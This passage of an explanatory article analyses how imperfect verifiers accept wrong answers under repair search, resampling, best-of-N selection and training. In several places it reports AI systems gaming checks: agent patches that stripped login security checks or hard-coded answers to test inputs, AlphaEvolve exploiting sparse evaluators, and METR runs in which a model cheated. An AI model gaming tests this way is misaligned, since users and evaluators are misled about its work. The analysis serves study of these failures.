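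Part of the problem was that correct patches were extremely rare among the candidates. Long and Rinard measured this for their own systems, SPR and Prophet. Both systems identify the statements most likely to contain the fault, apply a fixed set of changes, such as adding a condition or replacing a variable, and run the tests on the results. Long and Rinard tried 16 versions of the search space, which is the set of patches a system can generate, and let each search run for up to 12 hours per defect.

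For 45 of the 69 defects, no version of the search space contained a correct patch, so every patch that passed was wrong. The table shows SPR's results on the other 24 defects, using its standard search space. It lists the programming language PHP separately because PHP had 8,471 tests, while each of the other programs had between 12 and 773.

| | Other programs | PHP |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 11 | 13 |
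| Average number of patch templates per defect | 46,378 | 26,512 |
| Patches that passed the tests | 2,558 | 197 |
| Correct patches among them | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong share | 99.7% | 92% |

A template is a general form of a patch, such as "add some condition here", that can produce several patches. Most search spaces contained at most one correct patch, and none contained more than four. The base rate of correct patches was therefore on the order of one in tens of thousands.

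The tests weren't especially bad. Dividing the number of passing patches by the number of templates suggests an α of about 0.06% for PHP and 0.5% for the other programs. These estimates are rough because there were more patches than templates and some searches ran out of time. But they show how tests can reject more than 99% of wrong patches while more than 99% of the patches they accept are wrong.

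A larger search space can lead to fewer correct repairs. The largest version contained correct patches for 11 of the defects outside PHP, up from 6 in the standard version. But Prophet's first passing patch was correct for only 2 of these defects, down from 5. For PHP, the number fell from 10 to 4. Long and Rinard attribute the drop to having more candidates to test in the same 12 hours and more wrong patches that could pass before the search reached the correct one.

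The order of testing also mattered. SPR tried certain kinds of change first, following rules its developers had written, while Prophet ranked patches by their similarity to successful patches by human programmers. In the standard search space, SPR's first passing patch was right for 11 defects and wrong for 10 (48% wrong), while Prophet's was right for 15 and wrong for 7 (32% wrong). Trying more promising patches first raised the base rate of correct patches among those tested early, without making the tests stricter. These percentages leave out the 45 defects for which no correct patch was available.

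### Patches written by language models

Language models write correct patches much more often, and Rajan also measured how many of their passing patches are wrong. He used the public training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on 5,016 records of earlier agents at work. The developers had selected records whose patches passed the tests, so the tests determined what the new model learned from.

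Rajan set aside the patches that were identical to the correct fix and compared 873 of the others with it, one per task. The result depends heavily on what counts as wrong:

| Standard | Patches | Share of the 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the correct fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on an input the task description mentions | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong according to a language model's review of those 169 | 60 | 6.9% |

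The review classed 91 of the 169 differences as harmless, for instance because only the output's order or formatting changed, and left 18 undecided. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the task description more closely than the official fix. A second model, without access to the first review, also classed 56 of the 60 wrong patches as wrong, plus another 32. The share of wrong patches was therefore 6.4% if both reviews had to agree and 10.5% if either was enough.

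No person checked these judgements, and the language models that wrote the test inputs and reviewed the patches all came from the same family. Still, for 55 of the 60 patches, Rajan's software produced a new test that the official fix passes and the agent's patch fails. Some errors were serious. One patch removed security checks from a login system, and another recognised the inputs the tests used and returned stored answers.

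With the same method, Rajan found that 5.4% of 485 passing patches in a second training set, R2E-Gym, were wrong. On the public leaderboard for DeepSWE, language-model reviewers judged 12 of 1,344 passing patches, or 0.9%, to be wrong. TestJack, a later audit that Rajan cites, gives a much higher estimate. It generated new tests for 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, targeting requirements that each run might have violated, and refuted 34.4% of the runs. These results don't contradict each other, because TestJack covered different benchmarks and applied a different standard, but there is no single share of wrong patches that holds for all language-model work.

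Even the highest of these estimates is far below the 99.7% for SPR's passing patches outside PHP. The base rate of correct patches can explain much of the difference. SWE-agent-LM-32B solves 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. A model that is right 40% of the time produces 1.5 wrong patches for each right one. If its tests accept 5% of the wrong patches and all of the right ones, about 7% of the accepted patches are wrong. In a search space with one correct patch among 46,000, the same tests would accept about 2,300 wrong patches along with the correct one.

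## Why does the wrong share rise with more attempts?

The formula for the wrong share doesn't include the number of attempts, but a resampling loop may attempt an easy task once and a hard one two hundred times. Whether this makes the accepted answers less reliable depends on how much the tasks differ.

### Repeated attempts at one task

Suppose a language model makes independent attempts at a single task with *p* = 0.1, and the verifier has α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Each attempt has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 chance of being correct and accepted, and a 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 chance of being wrong and accepted. An accepted attempt is therefore ten times as likely to be right as wrong.

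Earlier rejections don't change these odds. For the first acceptance to come on attempt *k*, the verifier must reject the previous *k* − 1 attempts, which happens with probability 0.901^(*k*−1). This factor multiplies the chances of a right and a wrong acceptance equally, so it cancels out of the wrong share.

| Attempts allowed | Nothing accepted | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Wrong share |
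|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 35.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 90.4% | 9.0% | 9.1% |

More attempts only raise the chance that the loop returns an answer. The user gets more answers, but the same share of them are wrong.

An experiment with corrupted answer keys is consistent with this steady accumulation. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the keys of 20% of their mathematics problems with "0", so that the verifier would accept a wrong answer of 0. The model matched a corrupted key in 4.3% of samples with two attempts per problem and in 28.1% with sixteen. If each attempt had a constant 2.2% chance of a match, the shares would be about 4% and 30%.

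The wrong share stays constant as long as every attempt comes from the same source, even if the errors aren't random, as with the three sorting tests. It can change if an agent reads the error messages and revises its program, because *p* and α may then change from one attempt to the next. The constant share also doesn't apply to best-of-N, which doesn't stop at the first pass.

### Easy and hard tasks together

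Now suppose there are 10,000 tasks. The model's chance of solving a task on each attempt is *p* = 0.5 for half of them and *p* = 0.001 for the other half. The verifier has α = 0.01 and β = 0 on all of them, and the loop stops on a task as soon as an answer passes.

| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,505 | 75 | 2.9% |
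| 5 | 4,828 | 292 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 4,994 | 525 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5,144 | 1,979 | 28% |
| 100 | 5,255 | 3,089 | 37% |
| No limit | 5,405 | 4,595 | 46% |

The wrong share is 1.0% on the easy tasks and 91% on the hard ones, whatever the limit on attempts. But the limit changes how many accepted answers come from each group. With one attempt per task, 98% of the accepted answers are for easy tasks, because answers to hard tasks hardly ever pass. With no limit, every task gets one accepted answer, so half of the accepted answers are for hard tasks. The overall wrong share is then the average of 1.0% and 91%, or 46%.

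After ten attempts, the loop has finished nearly all of the easy tasks. Removing the limit at that point adds about 410 right answers and 4,070 wrong ones.

Putting the average base rate, 0.2505, into the formula gives a wrong share of 2.9%. This is correct for one attempt per task but far too low for a loop that continues until an attempt passes.

False acceptances also limit how long more attempts can help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on how to divide computing power between attempts and checks, shows that if α is above some minimum on every task, the success rate approaches its final level exponentially. With a minimum of 1%, and a verifier that accepts at least 1% of right answers, 300 attempts per task produce at least 95% of the successes the loop will ever have. By then, the verifier has accepted an answer even on most hopeless tasks, so the loop has stopped working on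 them.

### Rejections as evidence of difficulty

The same effect appears in a single task if its difficulty is unknown. Suppose the loop picks one of the 10,000 tasks at random. The chance that the task is hard starts at 50% and, by Bayes' rule, rises to 67% after one rejection, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. An answer accepted on the first attempt has a 2.9% chance of being wrong, compared with 38% for one accepted on the sixth attempt and 87% on the eleventh. The chance rises because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is one on which most passing answers are wrong, even though the rejections don't make later answers worse.

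Rejections are evidence of difficulty only if the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If α and β are the same on all tasks, the verifier rejects an attempt with probability 1 − α − *Jp*, where *J* is Youden's index. It therefore rejects attempts at harder tasks more often when *J* is positive. When *J* is zero, the rejection rate is the same on every task, so the wrong share doesn't rise with more attempts.

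Real tasks vary in difficulty. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) studies a loop that tries each unsolved problem once per round. A problem with success rate *p* is still unsolved after *n* rounds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the easy problems tend to be solved first. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the paper's fitted curve implies that the average success rate on the remaining problems falls to about 0.34/*n* after many rounds, or about 0.7% after 50. At that rate, about 60% of the answers accepted by a verifier with α = 0.01 and β = 0 would be wrong.

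Meir and colleagues also simulated imperfect verifiers on the model's recorded answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They kept each verifier's error rates the same for all problems, so the wrong share could rise only because the problems differed in difficulty. They report how many problems ended with an accepted right answer, and the wrong shares below are calculated from those figures.

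| Problems | α | β | Wrong share, one attempt each | Wrong share, attempts until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| GSM8K | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.08 | 0.15 | 9.8% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.25 | 0.05 | 23% | 37% |

The wrong share rises in every row, but by less than in the invented example, where the hard tasks were nearly impossible and made up half the total.

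### When the wrong share falls instead

More attempts raise the wrong share if the tasks that take longest to get an accepted answer also have the highest wrong shares. This is usually the case when α is similar across tasks, but not always. Suppose half of the tasks have *p* = 0.5 and loose tests with α = 0.5, while the other half have *p* = 0.1 and sound tests, and β is zero throughout. With one attempt each, 29% of the accepted answers are wrong, because most of them come from the tasks with loose tests. With attempts until acceptance, the share falls to 17%, because the tasks with sound tests then supply half of the accepted answers.

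*Variation in Verification* (2025) compared 15 language models as judges on problems from three domains. The judges accepted right answers much more often on easy problems than on hard ones, but difficulty had no systematic effect on how often they rejected wrong answers. So β was higher on hard problems, while α was roughly independent of difficulty. Hard problems also have a lower *p*, and both differences increase the wrong share on those problems. With judges like these, the wrong share should therefore usually rise with more attempts.

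### The ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl and colleagues measured what happens with real programs on HumanEval and MBPP. For each benchmark, they used a larger test set to check which of the programs accepted by the standard tests were right. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was the most accurate of them on HumanEval.

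They used these samples to estimate each model's ceiling, which is the accuracy it would reach if it could resample without limit. On each task, that accuracy is the share of passing programs that are right, and the ceiling is the average over all tasks. In the example with 10,000 tasks, the ceiling is 54%, so another model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt would beat this one however many attempts it made.

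On both benchmarks, a model's ceiling rose almost linearly with its accuracy on a single attempt. Many models' ceilings were below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling with these tests would let those models match it.

Weaker models' lower base rate of correct programs is enough to explain why they produce more false acceptances, even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that the reason is these models' poorer understanding of the tasks, but the results don't show that α is higher for weaker models. In the case that Gupta and Joshi cite, α was higher for the stronger generator.

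The gap between models came mostly from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. One HumanEval task asks for a program that sorts number words such as "three" and "one". Code Llama 7B wrote one that drops repeated words, the same mistake program A makes, and it still passed the standard tests.

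The ceilings depend on the larger test sets being right. Stroebl and colleagues argue that any mistakes in these sets would only make the real gaps bigger. This is true if the larger sets accept wrong programs, but not if they reject correct ones. They removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the standard tests failed the larger set, since this suggested a fault in the larger set. But the larger set may still wrongly reject some of the programs on the remaining tasks, since the inspection of MBPP programs described earlier found many such rejections. The MBPP ceilings may therefore be somewhat too low.

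### When another attempt does more harm than good

Extra attempts still add some right answers, so a ceiling alone doesn't make them harmful. The harm depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right answer 1 point, subtracted a fixed number of points for each wrong one, and gave 0 points if no program passed. They didn't subtract anything for computing time. They then shuffled the 200 HumanEval programs for each task 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every limit from 1 to 200 attempts.

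When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts to allow was 5 or fewer for all four plotted models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, accepting an answer raises the expected score only when the chance that it is wrong is below 1/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 4, this threshold is 20%. In the example with 10,000 tasks, 14% of the answers accepted on the fourth attempt are wrong, compared with 24% on the fifth, so the best limit is four attempts. Stopping there earns about 3,700 points, whereas resampling without a limit loses about 13,000.

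Stroebl and colleagues also built a model with two levels of difficulty, based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of the tasks are easy, with *p* = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with *p* = 0.13. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs and all of the right ones. The wrong share is then 16% for programs accepted on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the second attempt is worth making but the third is not.

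In the actual data, the wrong share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B, but only gradually for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models. Those two families also had a much higher best limit on attempts, especially when wrong answers carried a small penalty. The researchers found no intuitive reason for this difference. Llama-3.1-70B may solve most tasks almost at once and fail on a few nearly every time, so that only hard tasks remain after a few attempts. If a model's success rates are more evenly spread, the mix of remaining tasks changes more slowly.

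The low limits also depend on the penalty chosen for a wrong program, and the experiments give no evidence about how much harm a wrong program does in practice. A subtle bug in security software may do far more harm than a right program does good, while a user who checks every program anyway may lose only a few minutes. Counting the compute used would favour stopping earlier still. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a study of how to distribute attempts over many problems, found that models write longer outputs on problems they seldom solve, so attempts at hard problems tend to use more compute.

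### How often late acceptances are wrong in mathematics

Rao and colleagues studied the same effect in how training examples are selected. In the method they criticise, a model writes up to N answers to each problem, and each training pair consists of one answer that passed and one that failed. A problem contributes no pair if none of its answers pass, so raising N adds problems on which the model's answers rarely pass.

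They acknowledge that for a model with a fixed chance of solving a problem, the wrong share doesn't depend on N. Their Proposition 3.1 states that, among problems where the first acceptance comes on attempt N, the expected probability of a false acceptance rises strictly with N.

The proof assumes that α is the same for every problem, that β is zero, and that before any attempts all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Needing more attempts before the first acceptance makes low values of *p* more probable, and a lower *p* means a higher wrong share. With these assumptions, the expected wrong share works out as

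*N*α / (1 + *N*α).

For α = 0.05, the wrong share is 4.8% for answers accepted on the first attempt, 29% on the eighth and 50% on the twentieth. The exact numbers depend on the assumed spread of difficulties. If every problem had the same *p*, the share would not rise.

To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write up to eight answers to each problem and checked them with a verifier that compares final answers with a key. They grouped the problems by the number of attempts needed to get both a pass and a failure. Three people with mathematics PhDs reviewed 100 accepted answers from each group, and two language models reviewed 1,000 from each. The table gives the share that each reviewer judged to be false acceptances.

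| Reviewer | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The reviewers disagreed widely about how many answers were wrong, but all of them found more false acceptances in the groups that needed more attempts. With 100 answers per group, chance could easily explain the mathematicians' difference between 28% and 35%, but not the one between 28% and 49%. The mathematicians didn't know which group an answer came from, so that knowledge couldn't bias their judgments. However, only one of them judged each answer, so how often they would have agreed is unknown.

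These figures are surprisingly high for a verifier that compares final answers, since the rule-based checkers described earlier accepted very few wrong ones. The likely reason is that reviewers judged the answers by a stricter standard. The language-model reviewers had instructions to fail an answer with a correct result if its reasoning was unsound, and Rao and colleagues are particularly concerned about such lucky guesses. If the mathematicians applied the same standard, many of the false acceptances they found may have had the right final answer, and would be correct for a user who needs only the number.

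The three groups also contain different problems. The comparison supports the claim that problems needing more attempts have a higher wrong share, but it doesn't show that later answers to the same problem are worse than earlier ones. It also doesn't isolate the cause the proposition describes. The harder problems may have a lower *p*, or wrong reasoning on them may more often lead to an answer that matches the key, which would mean a higher α. One reviewed answer per problem isn't enough to estimate both rates for each problem, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

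## Why do the highest scores contain the most error?

Many verifiers give a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. A coding contest may rank programs by running time, a simulator may measure how far a virtual robot walks, and a language model may mark an answer from 0 to 10. Best-of-N then keeps the candidate with the highest score. Every such score is the sum of two parts:

score = quality + error

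Quality is the score a perfect verifier would give, and error is the actual score minus quality. A candidate can reach the top through high quality, a large positive error, or some of each. The top score therefore tends to be too high, even if the errors average zero over all candidates. The harm depends on how often very large errors occur and whether they are related to quality.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

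Oil companies ran into this problem when they bid for drilling rights. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described it in *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations* (1971). According to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding science saved*, the term "winner's curse" first appeared in that article. The engineers hypothesized that the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes this hypothesis and supports it with a mathematical model. A company's estimates may be too high on average for the tracts it wins, even if they are right on average for all the tracts it bids on.

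Suppose ten companies independently estimate the value of a tract worth $100 million, and their estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of $20 million. The highest of the ten estimates averages about $131 million. Bidding below its estimate gives a company some protection against overpaying, but often not enough. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class, and predicts that the average bid will be well below the value of the coins while the winning bid will exceed it.

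Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the same thing happens without rival bidders, whenever someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the person who picks it can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment rises to 1.54 with 10 options and 2.51 with 100.

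The options in this example are equally good, so all of the top score is error. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected the original paper's simulated figures for this effect in 2007 and found the same pattern.

### Normal errors

Now suppose the candidates differ in quality, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for error. The variance of the scores is then 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and error contributes 0.25 of it, or 20%. Because both distributions are normal, error is also expected to make up 20% of any particular score. A candidate that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6 and an expected error of 0.4.

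The table shows averages for the winner of a best-of-N selection. The last column gives the winner's quality if the scores contained no error.

| Candidates (N) | Top score | Winner's quality | Winner's error | Quality with error-free scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 0.86 | 3.85 |

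The winner's quality and error both grow with the number of candidates, N, so adding candidates always helps. Error stays at 20% of the winner's score, and the selection achieves 89% of the quality that error-free scores would give, whatever the value of N.

To avoid disappointment, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Here that means multiplying each score by 0.8. This corrects the estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't change which candidate wins, because all the scores shrink by the same factor.

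The adjustment can change the winner if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 on a test whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and another scores 2.5 on a test with a standard deviation of error of 0.5. The first score shrinks by half to 1.5 and the second by a fifth to 2.0, so the candidate with the lower original score is the better choice.

### Heavy-tailed errors

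The share of error stays constant only because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Stock-market returns are a common example.

Suppose quality is still normally distributed and the errors still have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the errors now follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

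| Score | Candidates that score at least this | Expected quality | Share of error | Expected quality if errors were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 30 | 1.7 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 220 | 2.2 | 26% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,300 | 2.0 | 51% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1 in 7,000 | 0.8 | 87% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1 in 35,000 | 0.4 | 96% | 8.0 |

Up to a score of about 3, the two kinds of error give similar results. Beyond that, a higher score indicates lower quality. The highest-scoring of a few hundred candidates typically gets around 3 and is a good answer, but the highest-scoring of 35,000 typically gets 10 or more and is barely better than a random candidate.

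The highest scores contain the most error because exceptional quality is rarer than exceptional error. With normal errors, a candidate is most likely to score 6 by combining very high quality with a fairly large error, and only about one in 25 million scores that high. With heavy-tailed errors, a score of 6 comes far more often from an ordinary candidate with a huge error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They considered a selection that keeps every candidate above some threshold score, and asked what happens to the expected quality as the threshold rises. It falls back to the average of all candidates if:

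- quality and error are independent;
- quality has a finite average;
- the error distribution is subexponential, which means that when two errors add up to a very large total, it is nearly always because one of them is huge;
- very high quality is sufficiently rarer than an equally large error.

Kwa and colleagues also proved an opposite result. If quality and error are independent, quality has no upper limit, and the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential curve, the expected quality grows without limit. Normally distributed errors meet the last condition.

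Kwa and colleagues' main results concern training a language model on a learned score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score and almost no penalty while being no better than the original. They prove only that such models exist, and note that training might not lead to them.

Researchers tested whether real scores have heavy tails using two reward models, which are language models trained to score text. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by another language model. Its scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify but consistent with light tails. A targeted search for high-scoring text raised the score from an average of 0.33 to only 2.24, and the other model would almost never write the text it found.

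These tests are reassuring about moderate selection, but they measured scores rather than errors, and 16,000 texts give little information about errors that occur once in a million. A verifier that scores answers from 0 to 10 can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, but it can still give a bad answer a 10.

### Errors that depend on quality

The assumption of independence matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a verifier that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes errors on mediocre ones. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality.

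Selection still fails because nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre answers. Among answers that score at least 4, only about one in 600 has a quality of 4 or more. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality falls to 0 as the score rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because mediocre answers near the upper end of the range need the least error to get a high score. Either way, stricter selection eventually stops raising the expected quality.

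Dependence between error and quality may explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimizing too hard for a learned score eventually lowers true quality, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those earlier reward models probably depended on quality. They also mention that those models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

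### A rare exploit

Some errors are exploits that outscore every honest answer. Suppose a verifier scores honest work exactly, but each candidate has a probability ε of containing such an exploit. The exploit wins if it occurs at least once among the N candidates, which has probability

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

The table uses ε = 1/10,000. The quality of honest answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the exploit has a quality of 0.

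| Candidates (N) | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.00 |

Up to about 1,000 candidates, the gain from a better honest winner outweighs the growing chance of an exploit. Beyond that, adding candidates makes the result worse. An exploit wins if it outscores the best honest candidate, no matter by how much.

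Small searches rarely reveal the problem. A tester who runs best-of-100 on 20 tasks has an 82% chance of seeing no exploit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves a related bound for yes-or-no verifiers when the system picks at random among the accepted answers. False acceptances then lower the success rate by at most N times the average α, so a small search performs almost as well as it would with a sound verifier.

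### Exploits in simulators, mathematics and time horizons

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects researchers' accounts of many such exploits found by evolutionary searches. In one case, a search evolved programs to brake landing aircraft, and a simulator gave better scores for lower forces on the aircraft. Some programs caused a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator gave a perfect score to landings that would have been disastrous in reality. In other cases, virtual creatures moved by exploiting small errors in the simulated physics.

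The collection consists of anecdotes, so it can't show how often such exploits occur. But the aircraft case closely fits the model of a rare exploit. No legitimate program could reduce the force to zero, so one that triggered the fault would outscore them all, and the search would then copy it.

Exploits also occur when scores come from mathematical formulas. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) reported them in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, after applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly modify programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function being positive at every point, but the evaluator checked only a limited number of points. The system could then score highly with a function that met the condition at those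 points but broke it in between. The error came from approximating an exact definition of quality on a computer.

Exploits can also distort estimates of how capable an AI system is. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR estimated a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs.

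METR doesn't consider these estimates robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The large range still shows that the result can depend largely on how a few dishonest successes are counted, because honest ones are rare near the limit of a model's abilities.

### The ROC curve

Choosing a threshold and accepting every answer that scores at or above it turns a score into a yes-or-no verdict. Raising the threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the acceptance rate of right answers, 1 − β, against the acceptance rate of wrong ones, α, at each threshold.

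Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out that two verifiers can have the same area but perform differently at the threshold that matters.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, showed that for a given question, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on the base rate *p*, N and the ROC curve. For N = 2, the area under the curve is all one needs to know about the verifier:

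accuracy of best-of-2 = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × area

Either both answers are right, or one is right and outscores the other. For very large N, the area no longer matters. The winner has an extremely high score, so accuracy depends on which answers get such scores, and the ROC curve shows this at its left end, where α is close to zero. If the curve starts at the origin with slope *m*, the accuracy approaches

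*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*).

The slope *m* is the ratio (1 − β)/α at a very strict threshold. The limiting accuracy is therefore one minus the wrong share from the Bayes' rule calculation, using the error rates at that threshold. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the accuracy approaches 100%. If an exploit outscores every right answer, *m* is zero and the accuracy approaches zero.

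The two verifiers from the earlier example with the same Youden's index also show how misleading a small test can be. The strict one accepts half of the right answers and no wrong ones, while the lenient one accepts all of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. If acceptance counts as a high score and rejection as a low one, both have an area of 0.75. Best-of-N picks at random among ties. With *p* = 0.1, the accuracy is:

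| Candidates (N) | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 43% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 18% |

At N = 2 the verifiers are indistinguishable, but at N = 100 one is nearly perfect and the other is almost useless.

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a verifier's accuracy levels off below 100%, testing it up to any given N cannot show what its accuracy will be at much larger N. Other possible verifiers would produce almost exactly the same results up to that N, including one whose accuracy eventually falls to zero and one whose accuracy rises to 100%.

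A concave ROC curve, whose slope never increases from left to right, rules out the fall to zero. A higher score is then never worse evidence than a lower one, so accuracy can't fall as N grows. The curve for the rare exploit isn't concave, because its left end is flat. Even with a concave curve, a small test can't show whether accuracy will keep rising.

The proof concerns verifiers that could exist, and real ones may be more predictable. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues used language models to mark answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On one question, several verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as verifiers when N was small, but their performance differed noticeably when N was larger.

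When the researchers estimated the ROC curves from 1,000 answers per question, they could closely predict accuracy on individual questions. So the outcome of a large selection can be predicted with enough data about the highest scores. Getting that data takes many candidates when errors are rare. A tester needs about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one exploit with ε = 1/10,000.

Dorner and colleagues showed that resampling with an ever stricter threshold approaches the same accuracy limit as best-of-N, and usually needs fewer candidates on average to reach a given accuracy. Changing the selection method therefore doesn't remove the ceiling set by the highest scores.

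### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Wrong answers can be more likely than right ones to get the highest scores (the left end of the ROC curve), even if right answers score higher on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, the average matters most when N is small and the standard deviation when N is large, because a group's top score rises with N at a rate roughly proportional to its standard deviation. If wrong answers have a lower average but a larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises with N and eventually falls to zero.

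The top wrong score catches up with the top right score at approximately

N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of right and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. The formula gives the scale of the turning point rather than the exact best N.

This turning point is very sensitive to the standard deviations. If right answers score 1.5 points higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, N* is about 90. Lowering the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.25 raises N* to about 66 million. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore change whether a search of 1,000 candidates appears safe or harmful.

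Yano and colleagues tested these ideas on existing data from mathematics, formal proof and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. They scored the answers with six reward models and simulated best-of-N by drawing repeatedly from these answers. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As N grew, accuracy usually rose more slowly than it would have with a perfect verifier, and in some cases it levelled off or fell.

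A larger variance alone doesn't prove that wrong answers will score highest. Their scores may vary more because some are very low, which doesn't affect a method that keeps only the highest. The cases in which accuracy fell are stronger evidence, because wrong answers must have scored highest there.

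## When does training turn a rare false acceptance into the usual behaviour?

Resampling and best-of-N don't change the source of the candidates, so an exploit that is rare among them stays rare however long selection runs. In breeding and training, outputs that the verifier accepts more often than average make up a growing share of each successive round. A wrongly accepted output that first appeared by chance can therefore become what the source usually produces.

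### The replicator equation

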